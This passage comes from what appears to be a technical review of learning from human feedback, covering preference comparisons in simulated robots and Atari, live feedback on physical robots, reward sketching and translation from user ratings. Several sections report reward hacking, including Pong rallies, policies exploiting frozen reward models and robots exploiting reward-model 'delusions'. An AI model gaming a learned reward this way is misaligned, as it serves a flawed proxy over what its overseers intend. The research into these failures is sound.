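On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Policies trained with 1,400 scripted comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes it easier to learn from. On most tasks, each human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a scripted one. Human comparisons were more useful than scripted ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, because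 the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

These comparisons between people and the script are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while each scripted result is an average of five, and on two of the eight tasks the labeller was one of the researchers. The instructions also told contractors what to value, which for Hopper, a one-legged robot, was movement to the right first and height second. The experiments therefore show that people can pass on a rule through short clips, but not that they can teach something nobody knows how to write down.

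The results on seven Atari games were mixed. With 3,300 scripted comparisons, the policy matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q*bert it got near that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it never matched it. Training on 5,500 human comparisons per game often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer scripted ones. On Q*bert the policy trained by people never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the policy trained by people beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. A policy exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

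The method is meant for behaviours that have no existing reward, so these test it better. Hopper learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from another 800, and an Enduro car learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300, although it had trouble when the background changed. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the outcome from videos, so the results show that such training is possible but not how reliably it works.

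The team estimated that the computing for one game cost about $25, and that five hours of labelling, enough for 5,000 comparisons, would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. This conclusion holds for judgments that take seconds and need no expertise. A specialist paid $50 an hour would cost $250 for the same five hours, ten times as much as the computing.

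### Clip length and the timing of labels

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time, using scripted answers. With the same number of comparisons, the robots performed much worse when trained on single frames instead of clips. Longer clips carried more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, labellers spend most of their time working out what is going on, while beyond a certain length the judging time grows in proportion to the clip. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in this way. A new project can find this length by timing a few labellers on clips of several lengths. The trouble with Q*bert suggests also checking that the labellers understand what they see.

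On the robot tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to each clip's exact total reward, because those totals vary widely in scale. On the games, neither method was consistently better.

When all the labels were collected at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same pattern of returns in endless rallies. The early clips came from a random player, which presumably missed the ball often and hardly ever won a point. A reward model fitted to those clips can learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good, and an endless rally is then one way to maximise its reward. Had labelling continued, the rallies would have appeared in the clips, and a labeller could have preferred a clip in which the player won the point.

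Labelling therefore has to continue while the policy changes. For the games, the researchers also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels did not outweigh new ones.

### Adding demonstrations

Learning from comparisons fails in some games because a policy that explores at random never does anything worth preferring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained the policy to imitate an expert game tester and then improved it with comparisons. They used nine games and up to 6,800 comparisons for each, most of them made by a script rather than a person.

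In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. Demonstrations made learning possible in both games, and they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Enduro, however, the expert played rather poorly, and adding the demonstrations made the policy worse.

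The team also tested whether a finished reward model can be reused. They froze the reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better than continued labelling in any game. It was far worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. This is a stronger warning than the Pong rallies, since these reward models had received labels throughout a successful run. They were accurate enough for the original policy's behaviour during that run, but a new policy could behave differently. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. With continued labelling, the score sometimes dropped but then recovered.

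They also ran the experiment with contractors who had no background in reinforcement learning. The contractors' feedback worked better than the script's in one game, about as well in most, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. Judgments the labellers meant to make caused more trouble. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the policy became passive.

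### Using fewer labels

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two main changes to the 2017 method. First, it starts with a period of exploration without labels, in which the policy earns reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. This gives labellers a variety of behaviour to compare. A random policy mostly twitches, so its clips look alike and comparing them reveals little. Second, PEBBLE reuses all past experience, recomputing its rewards after every update of the reward model, so the policy needs less new experience.

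With 1,400 scripted comparisons, PEBBLE did as well on three walking and running tasks as its learning algorithm did when trained on the true reward. A rebuilt version of the 2017 method fell short of its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with as many as 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also taught the simulated robot Hopper to backflip from 50 comparisons, while the 2017 method used 900. The researchers again labelled the comparisons themselves and judged the result from video, so the eighteenfold reduction is only a rough estimate.

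They also trained Walker, a two-legged robot, on the benchmark's own reward. It earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. Training on 200 human comparisons produced a natural walk on both legs. Scripted labellers base their answers on rewards like this one, so a high score with a scripted labeller can hide behaviour that people would reject.

Asking about the most informative pairs is meant to save labels, but the evidence is mixed. Selecting pairs by disagreement worsened performance on some of the 2017 tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice and dropped it. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, selecting by disagreement and selecting the pairs for which the reward model's prediction was closest to even both helped on a four-legged robot but not on two simpler ones. Scripted labellers do not slow down or tire when every question is a close call, so these tests probably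 overstate the benefit of selection. Random pairs are a reasonable default, but selection is worth trying when the task is hard and each label is expensive.

### Labellers who make mistakes

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of scripted labellers that imitate human weaknesses. One flips 10% of its answers. Another chooses at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly when the two clips are close in value. A short-sighted labeller gives most weight to the end of a clip, so an event ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one in the last step. A fourth skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of value, and a fifth declares a tie when the clips are close in value.

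Wrong answers often did serious damage, both to PEBBLE and to an updated version of the 2017 method. Label smoothing, a standard correction that makes the reward model less certain of each answer, did not repair the damage. Ties and skipped pairs did little harm, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than forcing a correct choice every time, so it makes sense to give labellers a button for each. Asking more questions early or late in training brought no great gain over spacing them evenly.

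The 10% rate of flipped answers is at the upper end of the error rates Ibarz and colleagues measured in people, and twice the 5% assumed in the 2017 reward models. But the scripted mistakes are accidental, and none of these labellers resembles the contractors who preferred hitting the ball to winning the point.

### Tests with real people

Tests with people other than an algorithm's authors are still uncommon. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested this way. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) says most robotics studies still use a scripted labeller because of cost. Many add B-Pref's simulated errors to make the labeller more realistic. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026)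 alters 16% or 28% of the labels.

One direct comparison comes from *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains policies on fixed recordings. Its human labels for the walking and hopping tasks came from *Preference Transformer* (2023), whose authors did the labelling themselves because they expected crowd workers to be less reliable. Four people from outside robotics labelled the other tasks.

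| Task | Labellers | Score with scripted labels | Score with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert recordings | Robotics researchers | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay recordings | Robotics researchers | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert recordings | Robotics researchers | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | Non-specialists | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | Non-specialists | 71.2 | 70.4 |
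| Sliding a plate | Non-specialists | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | Non-specialists | 57.6 | 56.8 |

The average falls only from 78.6 to 75.5, and nearly all of the loss comes from Walker, where specialists gave the labels, so lack of expertise can't explain it. Human judgments may match the score less closely for walking than for opening a door, because a door is either open or shut, while a walk can cover ground quickly and still look wrong. With only seven tasks, this is no more than a plausible explanation.

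Kharyal and colleagues likewise found only a small gap between human and simulated ratings. Eight participants each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two robot tasks. They used between 4 and 12 grades, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. But the clips came from a policy the researchers had trained on the true reward, so good behaviour was already in the data. Neither study tests what happens when people's answers decide which behaviour the policy tries next, which is how the contractors' labels went wrong in Pong and Breakout.

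The agreement can be much lower when the goal is a matter of style. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to fly continuous loops, using 1,000 comparisons by one person. That person had also written the reward for the task, yet their answers matched it on only 60.7% of the pairs without a tie, where coin tosses would give 50%. Part of the gap may come from how the pairs were chosen, since the program favoured those on which its reward models disagreed. The study also did not measure whether the person would answer the same question the same way twice. Even so, the policy trained on the human answers learned the manoeuvre and later flew it on a real drone. For a task like this, a good result with scripted labels is weak evidence that people would be satisfied.

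*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports similar disagreements among five volunteers, who in some comparisons mostly preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other one looked clumsy. However, the labelling screen showed each clip's true reward as a guide for doubtful cases, so the volunteers' labels are not independent of it and probably overstate how closely people agree with the script.

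*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd-sourced labels may mix several distinct preferences, which a method designed for one labeller struggles to fit. A single scripted labeller cannot reproduce this difficulty.

Researchers can also try to teach labellers to judge clips the way the preference model assumes they do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people learned to judge clips either by total reward or by how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, and then labelled 50 pairs. Both groups' labels fitted the rule they had been taught better than an untrained group's labels did. Teaching the shortfall rule also led to near-optimal policies more often. Teaching the total reward rule, which the Bradley-Terry loss for clips assumes, led to comparatively poor policies, so labels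 that fit the assumed formula better do not guarantee a better policy.

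## Teaching physical robots

Training a physical robot is slow, and any attempt may break something. Cabi and colleagues point out that a robot cannot practise faster than real time, while a program typically needs about 40 days of play to learn even a simple Atari game. They also cite a project in which seven robots made more than 580,000 attempts over several weeks to learn grasping alone. Motors wear out with use, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt.

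Physical robots are too slow for methods that need millions of fresh attempts. Cabi's robot made ten decisions a second, so two million steps would take 56 hours of uninterrupted movement. Roboticists therefore keep the task small enough for a person to teach it live, reuse recordings of earlier attempts, or start from a policy that can already do the task some of the time. The choice affects which kind of feedback is worth collecting.

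### Live approval and disapproval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches the learning program and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program predicts the feedback each available action would get and takes the action with the highest prediction. It corrects its predictions only when the trainer presses a key, because a trainer who does nothing may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

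TAMER ignores any feedback that later actions might earn. Knox and Stone argue that a trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it leads, so the program does not have to. This turns a reinforcement learning problem into a much easier supervised one.

A key press arrives late, however, and a fast learner has taken other actions by then. TAMER therefore divides the credit from each press among recent steps, according to how long people take to react. In one test, the learner acted every 0.15 seconds, and the researchers assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

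Nine people, at least a quarter of whom could not program, trained a Tetris player this way. By its third game, it cleared about 66 lines per game, while the other published methods cleared five or fewer at that stage. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Live feedback therefore produces a decent policy quickly but is a poor way to get an excellent one, which is often an acceptable trade-off on hardware.

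The first physical robot trained with TAMER was Nexi, a wheeled social robot. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe how Knox taught it five behaviours, such as approaching an object, keeping a conversational distance from it and turning away from it. Nexi chose among four actions based on its distance and angle to the object. Teaching it to approach the object took 27 minutes of active training.

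Nearly all the failed sessions happened because the trainer was mistaken about what the robot was doing or sensing. Nexi took a moment to start moving after it chose a new action, so feedback could be applied to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last at least a second and a half to prevent this. The tracking cameras also sometimes lost sight of the object, and the trainer kept judging moves that the robot had based on an outdated position. An audible alarm solved that problem. The remote control also had a button that stopped the robot before it hit anything.

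TAMER assumes that a key press rates an action by a fixed standard. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Depending on the participant, the dog's behaviour in the first two rounds was bad, mediocre or good, but everyone saw it take the same mediocre first step in the third. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave that step an average of 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after mediocre behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

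The team's algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as a judgment of how much better or worse an action was than what the policy usually does. REINFORCE gets the same quantity by subtracting a baseline from the reward, but in COACH the trainer makes the comparison. The algorithm makes an approved action more likely and a disapproved one less likely, in proportion to the strength of the feedback. Once the robot has learned a behaviour, the trainer can stop giving feedback, because the policy doesn't change without it.

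One of the researchers used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. To show why, the researchers rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and then rewarded it for driving towards a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once more for this, it drove off. That single reward was smaller than the total TAMER predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered that prediction below the one for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

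The two-minute figure comes from an expert trainer who knew the algorithm, and the researchers had built image features around the colours of the ball and the cylinder. Longer tasks need more structure, such as ready-made skills. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) combined such skills with this kind of feedback in a method called SEED, which learned three long tasks on a real robot. TAMER, given the same amount of feedback, never completed any of them. The trainers also did much better on their second attempt than their first, so a fair trial of live feedback should include a practice session.

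### Comparisons that the program chooses

Comparisons do not require anyone to react in time, but each answer carries at most one bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) consider learning from comparisons alone very inefficient for this reason. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tried to get more information from each answer by having a program design the questions.

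As in the early work of Akrour's group, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features that the researchers define, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. Only the weights are unknown. The program keeps track of which weights are still plausible and repeats three steps:

1. It constructs two trajectories that the car could really drive, chosen so that either answer would rule out as many of the plausible weights as possible.
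2. A person picks the better trajectory.
3. The program lowers the probability of weights that would have favoured the other one.

If a question splits the plausible weights evenly, either answer removes half of them. Ten such questions, answered without mistakes, would leave about a thousandth of them. In an autonomous driving task, the method converged on the desired reward faster than versions that did not select their questions or could not construct new trajectories. The team then tested it with real people.

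A question can be informative in theory but nearly impossible to answer. When a person is asked to choose between two trajectories, either answer may rule out about half of the plausible reward weights, yet the trajectories may look almost identical to that person. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) selects questions by balancing how much a correct answer would reveal with how confidently a person could give it. According to the paper, this reduces both wrong answers and indecision.

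A weighted sum of features can also be too simple to describe what a person prefers. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the sum with a flexible curve and tested the method with users on a robot arm that played mini-golf. The researchers still chose the features, so the method could not learn a preference about anything they had left out, however many answers users gave.

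### Curves drawn over recordings

Comparing two recordings of a robot yields only one answer, though each recording contains hundreds of moments. Cabi and colleagues collected more feedback from each recording with reward sketching, in which a labeller moves through the video and draws a curve from 0 to 1 to show how close the robot is to finishing the task. Only frames in which the robot has succeeded can be placed at the top of the scale. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

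Labellers largely agreed on which moments of a recording were better but, as with ratings, used the scale differently. The researchers therefore used the curves mainly to rank frames within one recording. If the curve is at 0.3 for one frame and 0.6 for another, the model has to score the second at least 0.1 higher. If the curve values differ by less than 0.2, the model can score the two frames in either order. A separate rule pushes the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and those of all other frames below 0.7.

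People sketched rewards for 894 recordings for lifting a green object and 1,201 for stacking it on a red one, about 2% and 3% of an archive of nearly 38,000. The reward model scored the rest, and the policy learned from the archive without moving the robot. It then lifted familiar objects in 80% of trials and stacked them in 60%. With unfamiliar objects, the rates were 50% and 40%. Each rate comes from only ten starting positions, so a single trial accounts for ten percentage points.

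When the team trained the lifting policy only on recordings of lifting, it failed every trial, even with the same reward model. Removing the recordings of the robot moving at random cut success with unfamiliar objects from 50% to 20%. Attempts that seem useless are therefore worth keeping, provided that a reward model can score them.

The first reward models usually gave high scores to behaviour that nobody wanted, errors the team called delusions. To correct them, the team ran the policy, sketched some of the recordings in which it exploited the error, and retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three rounds were usually enough.

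Sketching also works without an archive if the task is narrow. Starting from 100 demonstrations, a robot learned within eight hours to plug a USB stick into a computer in more than 80% of attempts. During that time, a person supplied about 65 more sketches. But the method needs a task in which progress runs in one direction. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to sketch walking, which is repetitive, or tasks in which the robot has to vary its speed.

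### Success labels and human corrections

A robot that already manages a task fairly often can learn from much simpler feedback. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how the company Physical Intelligence improved a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The team then ran it on the target task, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watched and took over when the robot went wrong.

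A single label for an attempt that lasts several minutes doesn't show which movements helped. The team's method, RECAP, adds a second network, the value function, which predicts how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so those actions were 20 steps better than usual. If the second prediction is 90 instead, they were 40 steps worse. Failed attempts get a large penalty, so movements that make failure more likely also score badly.

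RECAP then labels each action in the data "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its score exceeds a threshold for the task. The policy learns from all of the data by the target-reward method described earlier, with this label in place of a score. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for "positive" actions. This avoids policy gradients, which are hard to apply to networks that generate movements the way this one does.

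The expert's corrections count as positive whatever the value function predicts. That makes sense if the expert always acts well, but the policy then learns clumsy corrections as readily as skilful ones. Amin and colleagues also point out that taking over in the middle of a task is disruptive, that the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and that a person cannot make a robot slightly faster by correcting it. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and let it refine the details through its own practice.

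Practice on the robot more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test, people counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met this standard 97% of the time, without corrections or new demonstrations. Success labels are thus enough to remove a specific fault if the policy already avoids it some of the time.

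The training takes a lot of robot time. Each T-shirt attempt could last up to 200 seconds, so a round of 600 took up to 33 robot-hours, not counting the time to lay out the shirt again. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round had 600 attempts without an expert and 360 with one, at up to ten minutes each. Output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

Human judgments of success were both the training signal and the main measure of the result. This is reasonable for judging whether a box is on the stack, but it would not reveal a fault that the raters were not asked to look for, such as rough handling that leaves no trace.

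*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the recipe to a humanoid robot in a shop, and also treats every human correction as positive. Both projects retrain from the original model in each round instead of continuing from the latest one. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift.

A teacher can also correct a robot without taking over. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the teacher only tells the robot to increase or decrease an action, for example to steer further left. The method extends COACH, which is unrelated to the MacGlashan team's algorithm of the same name. Directional corrections give more information than disapproval because they show which way to change, but the teacher has to know which control was wrong, not just that the result was bad.

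### Comparisons on separate criteria

A success label or an overall comparison can't show that a run was good in one respect and bad in another. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that puts toast on a plate. In one run it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula as intended but drops the toast. Labellers asked which run is better overall will disagree with each other, or with their own answers a day later. If they split evenly, a Bradley-Terry model gives the two runs equal scores, without learning that the robot should use the spatula or that it should hold on to the toast.

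In Freeform Preference Learning, labellers watch two complete runs side by side and name the criteria that matter to them in ordinary language, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating. For each criterion, they choose the better run or call it a tie, and the researchers leave out the ties.

The reward model is a vision-language model that receives the video and a question about one criterion, such as "What is the score for speed?" It scores the video up to each moment, and the sum of these scores is the run's reward on that criterion. Training uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss, summed over the criteria.

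The criterion is given as text, so one model can score runs on every criterion, and what it learns from labels for "fast" also applies to "speed". In the toast example, it can score the spatula run higher for hygiene and the gripper run higher for plating.

The researchers select a set of criteria and score every run in the data on each, in standard deviations from the average. They keep these scores separate instead of combining them into one number. The policy is a vision-language-action model that learns by imitation, with the scores written into its instruction. For example, the instruction for a hygienic but slow run might include "hygiene: 1.5, speed: −0.8". To get good behaviour, the operator writes high values for every criterion. The robot then makes new attempts, labellers compare them, and the researchers retrain both models.

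Torne and colleagues tested the method on hardware in four tasks, with 20 trials per method. On average, the strongest alternative was imitating both the demonstrations and the robot's own successful runs.

| Task | Imitation, including successful runs | One overall preference | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 30% | 10% | 70% |
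| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube into the requested bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The average gain over the next best method is 38 percentage points. The bowl task favours the new method, since the requested bowl was one of the criteria and the alternatives scored no better than a random choice among three bowls. Without that task the gain is still 33 points. The 25-point lead on the shorts is less certain. With 20 trials per method, each figure has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could account for much of the lead.

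The result was not due to extra labels. For the toast, labellers compared 295 pairs on about five criteria each, while the overall-preference method used 1,492 comparisons, which is roughly the same number of answers. Its policy still did worse than plain imitation of the demonstrations, which succeeded 15% of the time. For the shorts, the researchers lacked the resources to match the number of answers, but they spent more labelling time on overall preferences than on the separate criteria.

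Labellers also gave answers about 1.85 times as fast when they judged separate criteria, because they watched each pair once and answered several questions about it. At that rate, judging a pair on five criteria takes about 2.7 times as long as giving a single judgement.

The advantage was smaller in one of the two simulated tasks, in which a robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order. The robot succeeded 84% of the time with separate criteria and 79% with overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error. A version of RECAP that learned only from success labels reached 17%, because the data contained few complete successes. The paper gives no success rate for that version on the real tasks, so it does not show which method is better on hardware.

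In the other simulated task, keeping the scores separate let a policy combine two qualities that never occurred together in its data. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right peg. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy placed the nut there in about 253 steps, while policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390. It also used the left peg, without retraining, when the researchers changed the requested scores.

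According to the paper, labellers named their own criteria only for the toast task, where they used 41 different labels covering six topics. The researchers supplied the criteria for the other three real tasks. Most of the evidence therefore supports asking about several criteria, and only the toast task tests whether labellers can be trusted to find them. The operator still has to choose which scores to request.

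### Reward models for many tasks

All of these projects collected labels for each new task. Two reward models from 2026, *RoboReward* and *Robometer*, are meant to score robots on many tasks, and *Robometer* learns from comparisons of trajectories. Torne and colleagues object that such models measure progress towards finishing a task and ignore how the robot does it. For example, a progress score would be the same whether the robot moved toast with a spatula or with its gripper.

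*How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) uses human preferences to tune a robot on a task where how the robot does the work matters most, since it can remove a vegetable's skin and still do it badly. Torne and colleagues count the project among the methods that learn a reward from choices between two robot behaviours. A ready-made progress score can reduce the number of human labels needed for a task like box assembly, but a team that cares about quality should first check that the score ranks a few careful runs above a few careless ones.

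### Choosing a form of feedback

The robot's initial ability matters more than the labellers' preferences. If the robot never succeeds, all the success labels are the same and comparisons are only between failures, so demonstrations should come first. Palan and colleagues used demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward and comparisons to refine it, and their users rated the results above those from demonstrations alone.

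Live feedback is the fastest option for teaching a small robot with a handful of actions and a behaviour that is visible within seconds. It needs a stop button, a trainer who can see what the robot senses, and some practice. It is better for customising a behaviour for one user than for reaching high reliability, and it is a bad choice when the effects of an action appear much later.

Labelling each attempt takes the least human work when the robot already succeeds some of the time and anyone can recognise success, but the robot may need hundreds of attempts per round. Having an expert who can take over is worthwhile if failures are expensive or the robot keeps getting stuck at the same point. If robot time is scarce but there is a large archive of recordings, curves make better use of those recordings, as long as the task has a clear direction of progress.

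Comparisons are the right kind of feedback for tasks where it matters how the robot does them. Questions designed by a program work well if a few known features cover everything that matters, as they might for driving style. Otherwise, asking about several criteria separately is safer.

A small trial can settle doubtful cases. Two or three people label the same twenty recordings, then explain the ones on which they differ. If they agree on the order but use different numbers, rankings are better training data than scores. If one of them cares about speed and another about spills, it is better to split the question before collecting more labels.

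## Improving a translation system

Translation systems normally learn from reference translations written by people. Writing one requires a good command of both languages, and many languages and specialised subjects have few of them. Rating a translation takes less skill. A Spanish-speaking shopper with school English may be unable to translate a product title into good Spanish, but can often tell that the Spanish title on the screen is garbled or leaves something out. Nguyen and colleagues add that even bilingual experts rate a translation much faster than they can write one. Platforms that show machine translations can also collect ratings for free, as Facebook did with a five-star scale. However, a rater who cannot read the original will miss a mistranslation that reads well.

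### From simulated ratings to real ones

In 2016, Sokolov and colleagues simulated user feedback with a program that gave each translation a single score, based on a hidden reference translation. Translation quality is usually scored this way with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulated feedback was as sparse as a real user's but far more consistent, and the score was also what the researchers wanted to increase.

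Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of the benefit would remain if the scores were more like human ratings. They distorted BLEU scores in several ways, estimating how much people's ratings vary from 7,200 translations that crowd workers had rated repeatedly. Rounding the scores to six or more grades did no harm, and the system still gained at least a point when the only grades were good and bad. Making the simulated rater harsh or generous usually reduced the gain by less than a tenth. Random variation reduced it most. In the crowd workers' data, a translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get 20 from one person and 80 from another, and noise of that size reduced the gain by about 30%.

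These results were encouraging, but every simulated rating depended only on translation quality and chance, so the noise averages out over many ratings. A real user may give a low rating because a parcel arrived late, and collecting more ratings from people with the same complaint does not correct the error.

### Star ratings from eBay users

In the eBay study, Kreutzer and colleagues had about 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 product titles, which eBay's system had translated from English into Spanish. Users could see the original title by hovering over the translation. Half of the titles had five stars.

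The researchers started with a system that had not been trained on product titles and had a BLEU score of 28.4. Training it directly on the star ratings gave a score of 28.2. They got the same score when they assigned the ratings to titles at random, so the real ratings had helped no more than random ones.

Adding a reward model did not help. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with users' ratings of titles it had not seen. Training against it raised the predicted rating by about 1.5 points from 53.9, but BLEU did not improve, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

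To find out what was wrong with the eBay users' ratings, the team had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the titles again. The annotators' ratings had almost no correlation with the users' (−0.05), but the annotators also hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most product titles are strings of keywords, whose translations are hard to judge, so the problem with the ratings was partly due to the task itself.

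Three other annotators said whether they agreed with the users' ratings. They accepted 42.3%, and tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. One title, for a packet of bean seeds, averaged 1.0 from users and 4.66 from the experts. The log doesn't show what the users were rating. They may have been judging the product, the photograph or the whole purchase, and eBay had not told them what the stars meant.

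### Queries and clicks as feedback

The same study also used feedback that users gave without being asked for an opinion. When a shopper searches in Spanish, eBay translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. The shopper then clicks on one. Kreutzer and colleagues assumed that someone who types a query wants to find something, and that a good translation of the title they click on will contain the words they typed.

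The system earned a reward for each word in its translation of a product title that also appeared in the shopper's query, with some allowance for spelling. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The system translated "candado" as "lock", but translated "lock" in the product's title back as "cerradura", a different Spanish word. The reward favoured "candado" because the query showed which words the shopper would have used. The click determined only which titles entered the data.

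The team used query recall as the reward, meaning the share of the query's words that appear in the translated title. A system trained on this reward alone would learn to just repeat the query, so the team prevented this by also training it to imitate the logged translations.

| System | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on eBay data | 28.4 | 46.0% |
| Trained on the logged translations, ignoring the feedback | 34.4 | 63.2% |
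| Trained with the query reward as well | 34.5 | 68.1% |

The full method raised query recall from 46.0% to 68.1% and BLEU by about six points. But the middle row shows that nearly all of the BLEU gain, and 17 of the 22 points of recall, came without any feedback. The system improved mainly because it had been trained on examples of translated product titles. The star ratings also helped little, if at all. Training on only the five-star translations gave a BLEU score of 34.4, and training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, a difference that chance could explain.

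The query reward itself added about five points of recall. That gain is useful for a shop, and imitation can't explain it, because the logged translations reached only 65.3%. Without the middle row, the eBay result would have looked like a large success for learning from clicks, so when assessing a similar project, it helps to look for a run on the same outputs with the feedback removed or shuffled.

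### Ratings against comparisons

Because the star ratings had failed, Kreutzer and colleagues ran a second study in 2018 to find out how to collect more reliable judgments. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks and had two systems translate each into English, which gave 800 translations. Sixteen university students rated translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared the two translations of each sentence. The students knew both languages, had instructions and had no purchase that could affect their judgments. Some items appeared twice, so the researchers could also check whether each student gave the same judgment both times.

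The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Normalisation is the correction described earlier for each person's grading habits.

| Judgments | Agreement between people | Average agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, normalised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Ratings, normalised, 8 most consistent people | 0.51 | 0.55 |
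| Comparisons, 5 most consistent people | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable until the researchers normalised the ratings. People seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing translations, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few participants. Students found comparisons slightly easier, although they struggled when both translations were similar or equally bad. Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error, especially in a long sentence with one small but essential mistake.

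A reward model trained on the normalised ratings raised the translation system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1, and one trained on the comparisons raised it to 27.8. Learning from the logged ratings without a reward model raised it to 27.5. Training on reference translations of the talks would have raised the score by as much as seven points.

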